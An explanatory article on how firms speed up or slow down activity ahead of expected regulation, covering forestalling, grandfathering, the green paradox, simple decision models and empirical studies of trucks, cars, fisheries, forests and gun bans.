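# Deploying Technology Ahead of Expected Regulation: History, Evidence and AI

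## What it means to deploy ahead of expected regulation

Governments usually announce a rule some time before it takes effect, and people use that time to act first. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the United Kingdom's official fiscal forecaster, found in *Forestalling ahead of property tax changes* that house buyers bring purchases forward when the government announces a tax change in advance, which costs the government revenue. Similarly, some companies that expect a restriction launch, build, buy or collect sooner than they otherwise would. The same could happen with artificial intelligence (AI), where governments are debating restrictions on systems that companies are already building and releasing.

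Front-running here means speeding up or enlarging an activity because one expects it to be restricted. In securities law, the term refers to an unrelated offence in which a broker trades ahead of a client's order. British tax officials call the behaviour described here forestalling. The OBR's *Behavioural responses to capital tax measures* defines forestalling as bringing activity forward while conditions remain favourable, and contrasts it with delaying a sale in the hope of better conditions later.

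An "anticipation effect" is any change in behaviour, faster or slower, that an expected rule causes before it is in force. Banks that expected to fall under Basel III, an international set of banking standards, slowed down. According to *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, they first lobbied and adjusted their financial reporting, then changed their business models to reduce their exposure before regulators had finalised the rule.

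### The life of a rule

US law requires federal agencies to publish most stages of rulemaking, so the stages are easy to identify. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the sequence.

Early signs of a coming rule include accidents, lawsuits and petitions, which can push an agency to regulate, and the Unified Agenda, a public document in which agencies list their plans twice a year. Each entry gives a projected date for the next step, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions*. A firm that acts at this point has the most time to build a factory or open a new market, but the least certainty, because the rule may differ from what it expected or never be issued. The Congressional Research Service also reports that some observers think the most critical part of rulemaking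 happens before the agency publishes a proposal.

Next the agency publishes a proposed rule and invites comments, typically for 30 to 60 days, or for 180 days or more if the subject is complex. A firm can learn from the draft which products the rule would cover, and perhaps which existing ones it would exempt, and plan its early activity around that. The firm's bet can still fail, because US rulemaking is often slow and an agency may terminate a proposal if commenters raise persuasive objections.

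By the time the agency adopts a final rule, most of the uncertainty about it is gone, but so is most of the time to deploy before it takes effect. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days if it is economically significant. A company can stockpile goods in a month, but it can't build a plant.

An activity must have begun by the cut-off date to count as existing and receive more lenient treatment. This date can matter more than any other to a firm deciding whether to hurry. If lawmakers set it at the effective date, the firm can qualify by starting at any time before the rule takes effect, but if they set it in the past, a firm that starts today gains nothing from the exemption. For this reason, Nash argues in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that a government distributing rights according to past behaviour should look at a period before it announced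 the plan.

The effective date is the day a rule starts to bind. A firm that launches early can earn revenue until then, even if the rule does not exempt existing products. Some rules also set later compliance dates, which give the firm more time. A firm that continues without complying after the last of these dates is breaking the law and relying on slow enforcement, rather than deploying ahead of regulation.

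Lead time is the period between when a rule becomes foreseeable and when it takes effect. In summer 2015, the British government announced that dividend tax rates would rise by 7.5 percentage points the following April, which gave shareholders about eight months of lead time. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forestalling* reports that they moved even more income into the tax year before the increase than forecasters had expected.

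The official timetable can understate lead time. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, filed a rule on remote access to advanced computing chips. It was an interim final rule, which lets an agency act at once and make changes afterwards if comments warrant them, and it took effect on publication three days later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that people had generally anticipated some of the revisions, but not others. For the anticipated revisions, lead time began before the filing.

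### Grandfathering, shifted and added activity, and lock-in

Grandfathering means exempting, wholly or for a time, what was in place before the cut-off date. For example, a building code may apply only to new houses. The exemption rewards whoever was there first, and *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of its environmental uses, finds that it removes the incentive to clean up before a rule arrives.

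The incentive can be even stronger in markets for pollution permits. Regulators often hand out permits in proportion to past emissions, so a firm that emits more before the market opens receives more permits. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The benefits of flipping environmental market rules* (2023), researcher Corbett Grainger explains that this "race to allocations" arises because firms have learned to expect such markets, whereas regulators could surprise them with the first ones.

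Activity brought forward to before a rule takes effect may change the total amount of activity, or it may only change the timing. In 2009 the British government announced a 50 per cent tax rate on incomes above £150,000 from April 2010. High earners took income early so that it would be taxed at 40 per cent. The OBR's *The impact of forestalling on income tax receipts* describes how this raised receipts for 2009-10 and then lowered them for two years.

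Added activity is activity that would not have happened at all without the expected rule. In November 2022 Oregon voters narrowly passed Measure 114, which would ban high-capacity gun magazines and tighten the requirements for buying a gun. It was due to start 30 days later, but litigation held it up, and lawmakers have since delayed it to January 2028. Bollman, Hansen and colleagues, in *Gun Policy and the Steel Paradox*, found that background checks rose 13.9% ahead of the vote and 157% immediately after it. Demand then returned to near its old level, without the matching slump that would have followed if buyers had only moved their purchases forward. Eighteen months later the state still had 63,000 more checks than the researchers would have expected without the measure.

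The researchers put that at about 66,000 guns, according to *Gun sales surged after Oregonians passed new restrictions, study finds* (Brynelson, 2026). Oregon does not track gun sales as some states do, so the team used background checks as a proxy and assumed 1.05 guns per check. Eighteen months is also too short to rule out that some buyers moved a purchase forward by several years. Still, the case shows that an expected rule can have effects even if it never comes into force. In *Oregon passed tighter gun restrictions. Gun demand surged instead* (2026), Bollman described this to Jefferson Public Radio as a bad outcome for anyone who wants fewer guns, because people respond to a change that does not come.

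Lock-in is a state in which a technology is so widely used that restricting it has become costly or politically hard. Petrol cars are the everyday example. Chen, Tebbe and Weber (2026), in *Anticipation Effects in Vehicle Markets*, point out that cars last a long time, so a rush to buy them before a restriction can fix emissions for years ahead. Each car also has an owner who would object to losing it. (The OBR uses "locking in" differently, for holding on to an asset and delaying its sale.)

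### Practices that resemble front-running

A company may grow quickly simply because its product sells, even where nobody expects a rule. When a rule arrives during a boom, such growth is hard to tell apart from front-running. For example, the e-cigarettes launched before the 2016 US approval rule entered a market that was growing anyway.

Moving an activity to a laxer jurisdiction changes where it happens but not when. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced US chips may rent time on them in a data centre in another country. The November 2026 chip rule addresses this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Hurrying to sign a rental contract before the November rule would have been front-running, but renting abroad to get around an existing ban is not.

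Breaking a law already in force also does not count as deploying ahead of expected regulation. When France passed a transport law that made Uber's UberPop service illegal, the ride-hailing company refused to shut the service down and paid its drivers' fines.

Uber is better known as an example of regulatory entrepreneurship, Pollman and Barry's (2017) term for running a business whose plan depends in large part on getting the law changed. A regulatory entrepreneur enters a business where the law is already unclear or hostile and plans to loosen it, whereas a front-runner operates under a permissive law and expects it to tighten. In a draft of the article, Barry and Pollman (2016) also distinguish regulatory entrepreneurship from ordinary lobbying, which established companies mostly use to defend businesses that are already legal, and from regulatory arbitrage, in which parties change the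 form of a transaction but not its substance to get better regulatory treatment.

Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city. It cut fares there and in Los Angeles by 25% and paid drivers the difference. Commentators said Uber aimed to grow "too big to ban", since each new rider would complain if a politician took the service away. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote to him. The state's transportation secretary soon told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

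The two practices can overlap, since both reward speed and aim at lock-in. In 2015, Uber faced an expected restriction in New York when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on the company. Uber put a "de Blasio" button in its app that showed users a 25-minute wait, its supporters sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. Barry and Pollman describe a campaign against the proposal, which is not front-running. Uber would have been front-running if it had also signed up drivers faster to get them on the road before the cap.

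Legal scholars disagree about how far to condemn the strategy. Barry and Pollman think it can help remove inefficient laws, but they expect companies to use their political power for their own benefit. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) is more favourable and argues that the strategy offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback.

### Four questions to ask of each case

Telling these practices apart, and judging whether front-running happened and mattered, comes down to four questions:

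1. Was a specific rule expected, with a scope and a date that firms could roughly foresee?
2. Did activity rise above the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had nobody expected a rule?
3. Is there evidence of intent, such as a document or statement in which the firm gives the coming rule as its reason?
4. Did acting early pay?

Before the 1994 US ban on certain semiautomatic "assault weapons", manufacturers had a specific rule to expect and a reason to hurry. Congress debated the ban during 1993 and 1994, and the final law exempted weapons made before 13 September 1994. In *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban*, Roth and Koper (1999) estimated that yearly production of five categories of these guns and their legal substitutes rose from an average of 91,000 in 1989–93 to about 204,000 in 1994. Over the same period, output of two brands of pistol that the ban did not cover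 fell from 283,000 to 184,000.

That comparison makes a general boom in gun production an unlikely explanation. The comparison is rough, though, because the pistols were a different kind of product and the 1994 total includes legal substitutes and some guns made after the ban.

The evidence on intent is indirect. Prices of the banned guns and magazines rose by more than 50 percent during the debate, and Roth and Koper infer that distributors, dealers and collectors were betting that these would become collectors' items. The bet failed for anyone still holding stock in the autumn. The price of an AR-15 rifle at least doubled in the year before the ban, then fell back to near its 1992 level, apparently because manufacturers had made too many exempt guns and brought out legal substitutes. A manufacturer that sold everything at the peak may have done well, but Roth and Koper don't report profits.

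### What each kind of evidence can answer

Economists can use a formal model to work out when a firm would gain from hurrying. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, for example, considers a firm that is not yet regulated and finds that incentives are most harmful when the firm expects a traditional grandfathering rule. A model cannot establish that any actual firm behaved this way.

Natural experiments are the best source on the counterfactual. *A Tale of Two Clams* compares two similar fisheries, only one of which expected a change in the rules, and finds that strategic behaviour depressed productivity in that one. The usual method for such comparisons, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the group that a rule affects and subtracts the change in a group that it does not affect:

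effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Front-running distorts the "affected before" figure. Sweden raised road taxes on high-emission cars in July 2018, seven months after announcing the reform. Chen and colleagues found that car registrations by individuals rose 22 percent before the start date and fell 19 percent after it. If the normal level is 100, a researcher who used the months just before the reform as the baseline would see a drop from 122 to 81, about a third, and would overstate the tax's effect.

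Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, treat the decision to adopt a policy and its implementation as two separate causes. Implementing a rule cannot affect earlier behaviour, but the decision to adopt it can change behaviour straight away. Researchers studying front-running need to measure that early effect. They usually cannot see who anticipated the policy, as *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) notes, and they cannot infer motives from totals.

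Case histories tell us more about a firm's motives and what happened to it, but they rarely include a counterfactual, and the famous ones tend to be about winners. *Uber Über Regulation?* found that regulators had approved ride-hailing companies in 77.5 percent of the 40 largest US cities. The companies mostly got their way, but this doesn't show that early growth was the reason. The music service Napster and the internet television company Aereo also built businesses whose legality was disputed, and both went bankrupt.

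Legal records are the most likely place to find evidence of a company's intent, because courts can compel it to hand over internal documents. But much of their content is argument by one side. In 2014, for example, New York's attorney general told a court that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York" in defiance of the law, which was an accusation rather than a finding. These records also exist only where a government or private party took the company to court.

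## Why an announced rule can speed firms up or slow them down

Economists and lawyers have developed the theory of front-running mainly for oil, land and factories. In each case, an owner compares acting now with acting later, and an expected rule changes the value of acting later. Whether the owner hurries or holds back depends largely on how the rule will treat what already exists.

### The green paradox

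In *Public policies against global warming* (2008), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that climate policies can speed up warming if they tighten over time, because the owners of oil, gas and coal will extract more before the policies reach full strength. He called this the green paradox.

The argument starts from a choice that every owner of an oil field faces. The owner can pump a barrel today and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later at a higher price. The two options are equally good when

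interest rate = expected yearly price rise ÷ (price − extraction cost)

In 2006 a barrel of oil sold for about $65 on average and cost about $10 to produce, so pumping one earned about $55. Invested at 5 per cent interest (a rate chosen for illustration), that $55 would grow by $2.75 in a year. An owner therefore pumps the barrel now unless they expect the price to rise by more than $2.75 over the year.

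Suppose the owner also sees a 3 per cent chance each year that a new government or a rival will seize the field. The owner adds this to the interest rate, and now needs an expected price rise of $4.40 to be willing to wait. A tax that is due to take a growing share of the owner's profits has the same effect. In Sinn's equations, if the share that the owner keeps shrinks by 3 per cent a year, the owner behaves exactly as if there were a 3 per cent yearly risk of losing the field.

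A constant tax on profits does not change when owners extract their oil. If the government takes 30 per cent whenever an owner pumps, the owner saves nothing by pumping sooner. Owners speed up extraction when they expect a higher tax later. Subsidies for solar power and better home insulation can have the same effect if owners expect them to reduce future demand for oil more than present demand.

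Sinn (2015), in *Introductory Comment—The Green Paradox*, gave a more general condition for any policy that lowers the price producers receive. Owners extract sooner if the present value of the expected price loss grows over time, later if it shrinks, and at the same pace if it stays constant. The present value is the loss discounted by the interest the owner could earn in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, a policy that costs producers $10 a barrel this year and $10.50 next year does not change when they extract. They extract sooner if next year's loss is $15 instead, and later if it stays at $10.

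A government could therefore slow extraction by starting with a strict policy and tightening it only gradually. Sinn doubts that any government could keep to such a plan, because it cannot bind its successors. The owners know that later governments will face pressure to tighten faster as the world warms.

*An Introduction to the Green Paradox* (Jensen, Mohlin and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple model to show how announcing a future climate policy may raise emissions today. Sinn's own evidence for the paradox is thin. He believes it explains why inflation-adjusted oil prices in April 2015 were about the same as just before they jumped in May 1979. He also points out that Germany had less than 2 per cent of the world's lignite (brown coal) but accounted for 17 per cent of global extraction, which he attributes to mine owners' fear of the German Green Party. But many other things affect oil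 prices and coal mining, and Sinn acknowledged that there had been very little empirical research on the paradox.

The result also assumes that owners will eventually sell all their fuel. If they do, a policy can only change when they extract it, and all the extra extraction today is shifted from later. But if the remaining fuel becomes too expensive to extract before it runs out, a lasting policy against fossil fuels leaves some of it in the ground for good. Total extraction then falls, even if some of it happens sooner.

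Most companies do not own a fixed stock like this. Oil pumped now leaves less to pump later, but a company that launches a product early can keep selling it for years. An early launch may therefore increase total activity as well as bring it forward.

### Land, factories and exemptions

*Natural Preservation and the Race to Develop* (Dana, 1995) applied the idea to land-use law. A landowner who expects a rule protecting natural land has a reason to build before it arrives. For example, the owner of a wetland near a growing town might normally wait ten years to build houses there. If a preservation rule might arrive in the meantime, waiting could mean never building at all. Building now avoids that risk, though the houses may sell for less.

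This race to develop only makes sense if the rule will exempt houses built before it takes effect. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, notes that US zoning rules often let earlier buildings stand indefinitely, even if they break the new requirements. Safety and health rules are more likely to cover existing buildings. Some towns, for example, have made owners replace their septic tanks with a sewer connection. The race should be weaker before a rule that covers existing buildings.

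A planned highway has the opposite effect. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, points out that the more likely a highway is to cross a site, the more likely a building there is to become worthless, so an owner who expects no compensation will build less. Both owners expect the government to restrict their land, but only the first expects to keep the building.

Kaplow (1986) had earlier laid out the underlying argument in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, that uncertainty about what the government will do is much like other kinds of uncertainty that businesses face. His later article compares this uncertainty to flood risk. Companies invest too much in a product that may prove harmful if they expect relief when the government bans it, just as people build too much on a flood plain if they expect the government to cover their losses. Without relief, the more likely a ban is, the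 more it discourages investment.

Grandfathering is one form of relief, so firms that expect it have one less reason to hold back. It can also give them a reason to hurry before the cut-off date. Kaplow notes that if the government delays a new rule, investors may speed up to qualify for the old treatment, especially if the exemption will outlast the delay. Shavell similarly predicts that a new entrant that would have started a harmful activity later may start now, so that it can operate more cheaply once the rule arrives.

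The exemption may even leave a firm better off than if there had been no rule. If a ban applies only to new manufacturers, the existing ones face no new competitors.

After the cut-off date, grandfathering slows firms down. Under the US Clean Air Act, power plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter standards for new ones, and many were still running when Shavell wrote in 2008. Heavily modifying a plant could end its exemption, so owners had a reason to avoid useful changes. Shavell cites Nash and Revesz's *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (2007) as one criticism of exemptions that never expire. Firms also have more reason to hurry to qualify for an exemption that lasts as long as the plant than for one that ends after three years.

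### A simple decision rule

These arguments fit into one inequality. A firm hurries if

V + p × g × C > H + F

V is the profit from the extra months on the market, p is the chance that the rule arrives, and g is the chance that the firm will be exempt if it does. C is the cost of complying, which an exempt firm avoids. If the rule is a ban, C is the profit the firm would lose. The costs of launching early are H, the cost of hurrying, such as overtime or the returns and repairs from selling an unfinished product, and F, the penalties the firm expects for launching early.

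Suppose the extra months are worth $12 million to a firm, hurrying costs $20 million, and the firm expects no penalties. The numbers here and in the rest of this section are illustrative. If the firm expects no rule, it waits, because hurrying would lose it $8 million.

Now suppose the firm sees a 60 per cent chance of a rule that would cost $40 million to comply with, and an 80 per cent chance of being exempt if it launches before the rule. The expected value of the exemption is 0.6 × 0.8 × $40 million, or $19.2 million. The firm would now gain a net $11.2 million by hurrying, so it launches early.

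If the chance of an exemption, g, falls below one third, the exemption's expected value no longer covers the $8 million shortfall, and the firm waits. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others held fixed, to change the firm's decision.

| | Illustrative value | The firm waits if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra months (V) | $12m | below $0.8m |
| Chance of the rule (p) | 60% | below 25% |
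| Chance of being exempt (g) | 80% | below 33% |
| Compliance cost avoided (C) | $40m | below $16.7m |
| Cost of hurrying (H) | $20m | above $31.2m |
| Expected penalties (F) | $0 | above $11.2m |

If the firm in this example did not expect a rule, it would lose money by launching early. If V were $25 million instead, it would launch early whether or not it expected a rule, so the launch would not be evidence of front-running, even if a rule soon followed.

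### Why some firms slow down

The inequality doesn't account for firms that hurry and then fail to get the exemption, which may have to pay more than firms that waited. Shavell gives the example of a factory built without a scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from smoke. Adding one later might require renovations, whereas a company that knows it will need one can plan for it from the start.

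Suppose that altering the finished product would cost our firm $30 million on top of the normal $40 million. There is a 12 per cent chance that the rule arrives and the firm is not exempt (0.6 × 0.2), so the extra cost lowers the expected gain from hurrying by $3.6 million, to $7.6 million. The firm still hurries, but hurrying is now worthwhile only if the chance of exemption is at least 62 per cent, up from 33 per cent.

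Retroactive liability, which makes a company pay for harm it caused before a rule existed, can be a stronger deterrent. Kaplow argues that if producers expect it, they will consider the full harm of their products from the start and make less of any product that might be dangerous. In the worked example, a one-in-five chance of having to pay $60 million would be enough to make the firm wait. Launching early may also increase what the firm owes, because it sells more of the product before anyone discovers the harm.

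Even without liability, a firm may want to see the rule before it commits money. Waiting has an option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. This value matters most for steps that are hard to reverse. Shavell mentions the standard example of a forest, which its owner should not cut down before finding out how valuable it is to the environment.

Suppose a plant costs $100 million to build and will earn $130 million if there is no new rule, or $60 million if a rule applies to it. If the chance of a rule is 40 per cent, building now gives an expected profit of $2 million. A company that waits to find out will build only if there is no rule, which gives it a 60 per cent chance of making $30 million. Waiting is therefore worth $18 million, less any profit lost during the delay.

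If the rule is certain to exempt existing plants, however, building now earns $30 million whatever happens, so the company should start at once. Ignoring the cost of delay, it should build now if the chance of an exemption is above 57 per cent and otherwise wait. Uncertainty about a rule can therefore either speed up investment or delay it, depending on how likely an exemption is.

Something similar may happen with oil. According to Sinn, Bohn and Deacon (2000) found that political risk may slow extraction, because it discourages companies from exploring new fields and investing in technology. They also found that frequent coups and constitutional changes tend to speed extraction up. Both findings can be right, since an owner who might lose a field has a reason to empty the existing wells quickly and to avoid paying for new ones.

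Some firms respond by complying early. If a firm doubts that it will be exempt, it can design its product to meet the expected rule and avoid expensive changes later. It may then launch at its normal pace, because it has less to gain from an exemption. In the worked example, the firm no longer hurries if designing for the rule from the start cuts its compliance cost from $40 million to $15 million. The banks that reduced their exposure before regulators finalised Basel III also adjusted early. Complying early is risky because the final rule may require something different.

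Business customers may also refuse to buy equipment that they might soon have to replace, which reduces the value of launching early. Other customers buy while they still can, as American gun buyers did before the 1994 ban. Customers are most likely to hold back if the rule will apply to products already in use, and to rush if it will exempt those products.

### Competition and lock-in

A firm may also hurry because it expects its rivals to. Sinn describes the early years of Texas oil, when farmers found that their land lay over a common pool. A neighbour could pump out any oil that a farmer left in the ground, so the farmers as a group extracted it too fast. The industry largely solved this by merging fields or agreeing on how to share them.

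An expected rule can create a similar race between companies that would each prefer to wait. If the chance of an exemption in the worked example were only 20 per cent, the exemption would be worth $4.8 million, and a firm acting alone would lose $3.2 million by hurrying. But suppose the firm has a rival in the same position, and that if only one of them launches early, it takes $5 million of business from the other. If the rival waits, the firm gains $1.8 million by hurrying. If the rival hurries, the firm loses $3.2 million by hurrying too, but would lose $5 million by waiting. Each firm therefore hurries whatever the other does, and both end up $3.2 million worse off than if they had both waited.

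In this example, competition means that a one-in-eight chance of exemption is enough to start a rush, instead of one in three. Without the expected rule, neither firm would rush, because the $5 million of business at stake is less than the $8 million that an early launch loses. If that business were worth more than $8 million, competition alone would start the rush.

Hurrying becomes less worthwhile when many firms do it at once, because they bid up the price of contractors and materials and may produce more than they can sell. AR-15 makers overproduced in this way before the 1994 ban.

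So far this section has treated p, the chance of the rule, as fixed, but firms can lower it through lock-in. Shavell argues that if the government cannot exempt existing activity, the case for leaving the law alone gets stronger as more people take part, as their investments become more durable and expensive, and as the cost of changing over rises. This is advice to lawmakers rather than a forecast of what they will do, but a company can use the argument once its product is widely used, and lawmakers may also fear angering its customers.

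Lock-in matters most to a firm that expects no exemption. In the worked example, hurrying would leave such a firm $8 million worse off if it had no effect on the chance of the rule. Each percentage point the firm takes off that chance saves it $400,000, so it would need to cut the chance from 60 to 40 per cent to break even. A small company can rarely expect to do that, but a dominant one might. Smaller firms also benefit if a large competitor makes the rule less likely, so they can leave that competitor to bear the cost.

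Rushing can also make a rule more likely, because accidents are one reason agencies regulate. If a careless launch raised the chance of the rule from 60 to 80 per cent, a firm with no chance of exemption would expect to lose another $8 million, while a firm with an 80 per cent chance of exemption would expect to lose only another $1.6 million. Most of the cost would fall on companies that had not yet launched.

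### Three predictions

**Rushes should grow with lead time.** With more notice, a firm can finish larger projects before the rule takes effect, without paying for much overtime. If a rule takes effect with no warning, there should be no rush, and any surge before it must have another cause. The effect should weaken for very distant rules, because a cost ten years away matters less today and the firm has time to redesign its product.

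**Rushes should be larger when grandfathering is more generous, and largest when firms are confident of an exemption that lasts for the life of the product.** If a rule will treat old and new activity alike, firms may still hurry to make sales before it takes effect, but they will probably put off expensive, long-lived investments. This is hard to test by simply comparing rules, because governments do not grant exemptions at random. Shavell argues that governments should exempt existing activity when changing it would cost more than the harm prevented. If they do, generous exemptions will be most common in industries where changes are expensive, and those industries may differ in other ways too.

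**Rushes should be larger when the activity is easy to reschedule.** Kaplow gives the example of a government that switches its tax year from July–June to January–December. If the change left six months untaxed, people would move a great deal of business into those months, and if it taxed six months twice, they would move business out. A company can easily change the date of a dividend, but building a power plant earlier is expensive. When activity is easy to move, much of the surge before a deadline would have happened later anyway, so a slump should follow.

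## Measured effects of announced rules on trucks, cars, fishing, forestry and oil

Economists have tested these predictions mainly where data already exist, such as on vehicle sales, fishing boat movements, timber harvests and oil prices. Researchers also have to estimate what people would have done if they had not expected a rule, which is harder than measuring what they did. Several of the best-known results depend heavily on the method used for that estimate.

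### Trucks and cars

New emission standards usually apply only to new vehicles, so a haulage company can avoid the cost by buying trucks before the standards take effect. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced pollution standards for heavy trucks that many people regard as its most important action on trucks in 25 years. In *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017) looked for a rush of early buying in monthly US sales of the heaviest freight trucks from 1991 to 2015.

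Every US buyer faced the same standards, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins instead predicted each month's sales from the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the season, and compared the predictions with actual sales. In each of the months before the standards took effect, companies bought several thousand more trucks than predicted, and in each of the months afterwards they bought fewer than predicted, by about the same number. This suggests that nearly all of the extra purchases were ones companies would otherwise have made later.

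This design cannot rule out other causes, such as freight companies having an unrelated reason to buy heavily just before the standards and cut back just after. The model also removes each year's average, so it would miss part of a rush that lasted most of a year.

An early buyer may run a truck without the new controls for many years, but the purchase may also lead to an older, dirtier truck being scrapped sooner. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins include both effects in their theory, which does not establish which is larger.

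Chen and colleagues estimated both in Sweden. The 2018 reform gave buyers of low-emission cars a bonus and charged a higher road tax on other new cars for their first three years. Cars first registered before July 2018 kept the old rate. For a diesel Volvo XC60 costing about $47,000, the new tax was $716 a year, or roughly $2,150 over three years, so buying early saved less than 5 per cent of the car's price.

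Even so, many people hurried to register cars before the start date. The researchers used Sweden's vehicle register, which covers every passenger car, to compare registrations in the seven months after the announcement with earlier months. They adjusted for the season, the economy, the oil price and neighbourhood characteristics. Company registrations rose 25 per cent before the start date and fell 24 per cent after it, while registrations by individuals rose 22 per cent and then fell 19 per cent. In total, individuals registered about 21,600 extra cars and companies about 17,600.

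Subtracting the slump from the rush gives an estimate of how many cars were added. For individuals, monthly registrations rose by 36.7 cars per 100,000 people and then fell by 32.7. The difference of 4 comes to about 2,400 cars over the seven months, or 11 per cent of the rush. The same calculation for companies gives about 1,100 cars, or 6 per cent, but the company estimates are too imprecise to show that any were added.

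The figure for individuals is more reliable, though it may be too high. Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not close when they tracked registrations for longer, but their data end in July 2019 because buyers then began to anticipate another reform. They would therefore count anyone who bought a car two years early as an additional buyer.

As in the truck study, there was no unaffected group for comparison, but electric cars provide a check. Individuals registered 24 per cent fewer electric cars and plug-in hybrids before the reform and 54 per cent more afterwards, apparently because they were waiting for the bonus. A general boom in car sales would not explain why registrations of petrol cars rose while those of electric cars fell.

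Dealers made the rush larger by building up their stocks and registering high-emission cars themselves before July, then selling them later at the old tax rate. Their buyers did not need to hurry or even know about the reform. High-income individuals and high-revenue companies also responded more strongly, probably because they could more easily afford to buy a car earlier than planned.

The cars registered early emitted more carbon dioxide per kilometre than usual, by 2.0 per cent for those registered by individuals and 3.2 per cent for those registered by companies. After subtracting the benefit of retiring old cars sooner, Chen and colleagues put the environmental cost of the rush at about $28 million, equal to roughly a fifth of the scheme's 2019 budget. Most of the cost came from added cars among individuals and from dirtier cars among companies.

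Their paper also has a result about how high such a tax should be. In their model, a driver chooses between a petrol and an electric car and buys either now or later, and the government taxes only petrol cars bought later. If the tax comes as a surprise, the best rate equals the extra damage that a petrol car does over its lifetime compared with an electric one. If drivers know about the tax in advance, some avoid it by switching to an electric car, which reduces pollution, but others avoid it by buying a petrol car now, which does not. Leaving out discounting, the formula simplifies to

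best tax = (1 − α) × (damage from a petrol car − damage from an electric car)

Here α is the share of drivers avoiding an announced tax who buy a petrol car early instead of switching to electric. Suppose, for illustration, that a petrol car does $5,000 of damage and an electric car $2,000. The best tax is then $3,000 if it comes as a surprise, but $1,500 if it is announced and α is one half. A government that announces a tax well ahead therefore has to accept either a rush to buy petrol cars or a weaker tax than it would otherwise want.

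### Fishing grounds and forests

Kiribati, a Pacific island nation, closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. The area is about the size of California. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) dates the first online mention of a possible full closure to September 2013, which gave fishing fleets about 16 months of lead time.

They used satellite tracking to measure daily fishing hours in the area and compared them with those in the waters around the Line and Gilbert Islands, which also belong to Kiribati. These waters contain mostly the same species of tuna and are 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, far enough to limit how many boats moved from one area to the other. Fishing followed nearly the same trend in both places until August 2013, then rose in the Phoenix Islands by 130 per cent relative to the comparison area. The extra fishing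 equalled the amount the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

The result surprised economists because nobody owns the fish. If boats already compete until no profit is left, an expected closure gives them no reason to fish more. McDermott and colleagues suggest that some fleets had something close to ownership, because Kiribati limits access to its waters and experienced crews know those waters better than newcomers do. Fleets that already fished heavily in the area accounted for most of the increase, which fits this explanation.

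Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues (2018), in *Unraveling the blue paradox*, reject the finding and attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They point out that fishing also increased in other countries' waters and on the high seas.

McDermott and colleagues adjusted for sea surface temperature, which made little difference to their result. This only partly accounts for El Niño, which can affect where tuna gather in ways that local temperature does not fully capture. The distance between the two areas also makes it more likely that the fish did better in one than in the other, although it makes it less likely that boats moved between them. The 130 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of front-running until someone compares the Phoenix Islands with waters that had similar El Niño conditions and no expected closure.

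In 2016 the US government gave two months' notice before excluding tuna boats from the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts Marine National Monument, off the Atlantic coast. Tuna boats appeared inside the monument after the announcement, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* compares them with boats just outside the boundary and finds the same increase there, because fishing was good in the whole area that autumn. Squid and mackerel boats did not respond to the announcement either, since the two months fell outside their main seasons.

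Comparing the monument with nearby waters is imperfect, because boats that came for a last chance to fish in the monument might also have fished next to it. But a researcher who compared the monument only with its own earlier years would have reported a rush.

Forest owners have more time to act than fishing crews. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species that lives on private land. The red-cockaded woodpecker, one such species, usually nests in pines more than 70 years old. Owners can cut old pines freely if no woodpeckers live there, but may lose that right if woodpeckers move in. Federal guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and estimates of the lost timber income for a colony on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

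Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, work out that an owner gains by cutting early if

chance that birds arrive × chance that officials find them × income lost > cost of cutting early

The earlier decision rule applies here with a guaranteed exemption for owners who cut their old trees, because woodpeckers will not settle on land without them. If an owner stands to lose $100,000 and the two chances multiply to 10 per cent, cutting early pays if it costs less than $10,000.

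To test this, Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, taken in the mid-1980s and again around 1990. They compared plots near many woodpecker colonies with similar plots near few or none. The predicted chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand between the surveys was 44.1 per cent with no colonies within 15 miles, 44.3 per cent with 7 and 50.9 per cent with 171. Owners in the areas with the most colonies also cut their trees up to 3.3 years younger.

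A small change in the average may reflect large changes by a few landowners. Lueck and Michael calculate that if one owner in ten cut trees at 40 years old instead of 70, the average age at cutting would fall by three years. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting at 40 years instead of 80 after woodpeckers settled on part of his land. Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting in the state removed between 5,000 and 15,000 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. For comparison, the Sandhills region, where the birds were most numerous, had 371 active colonies in 1990.

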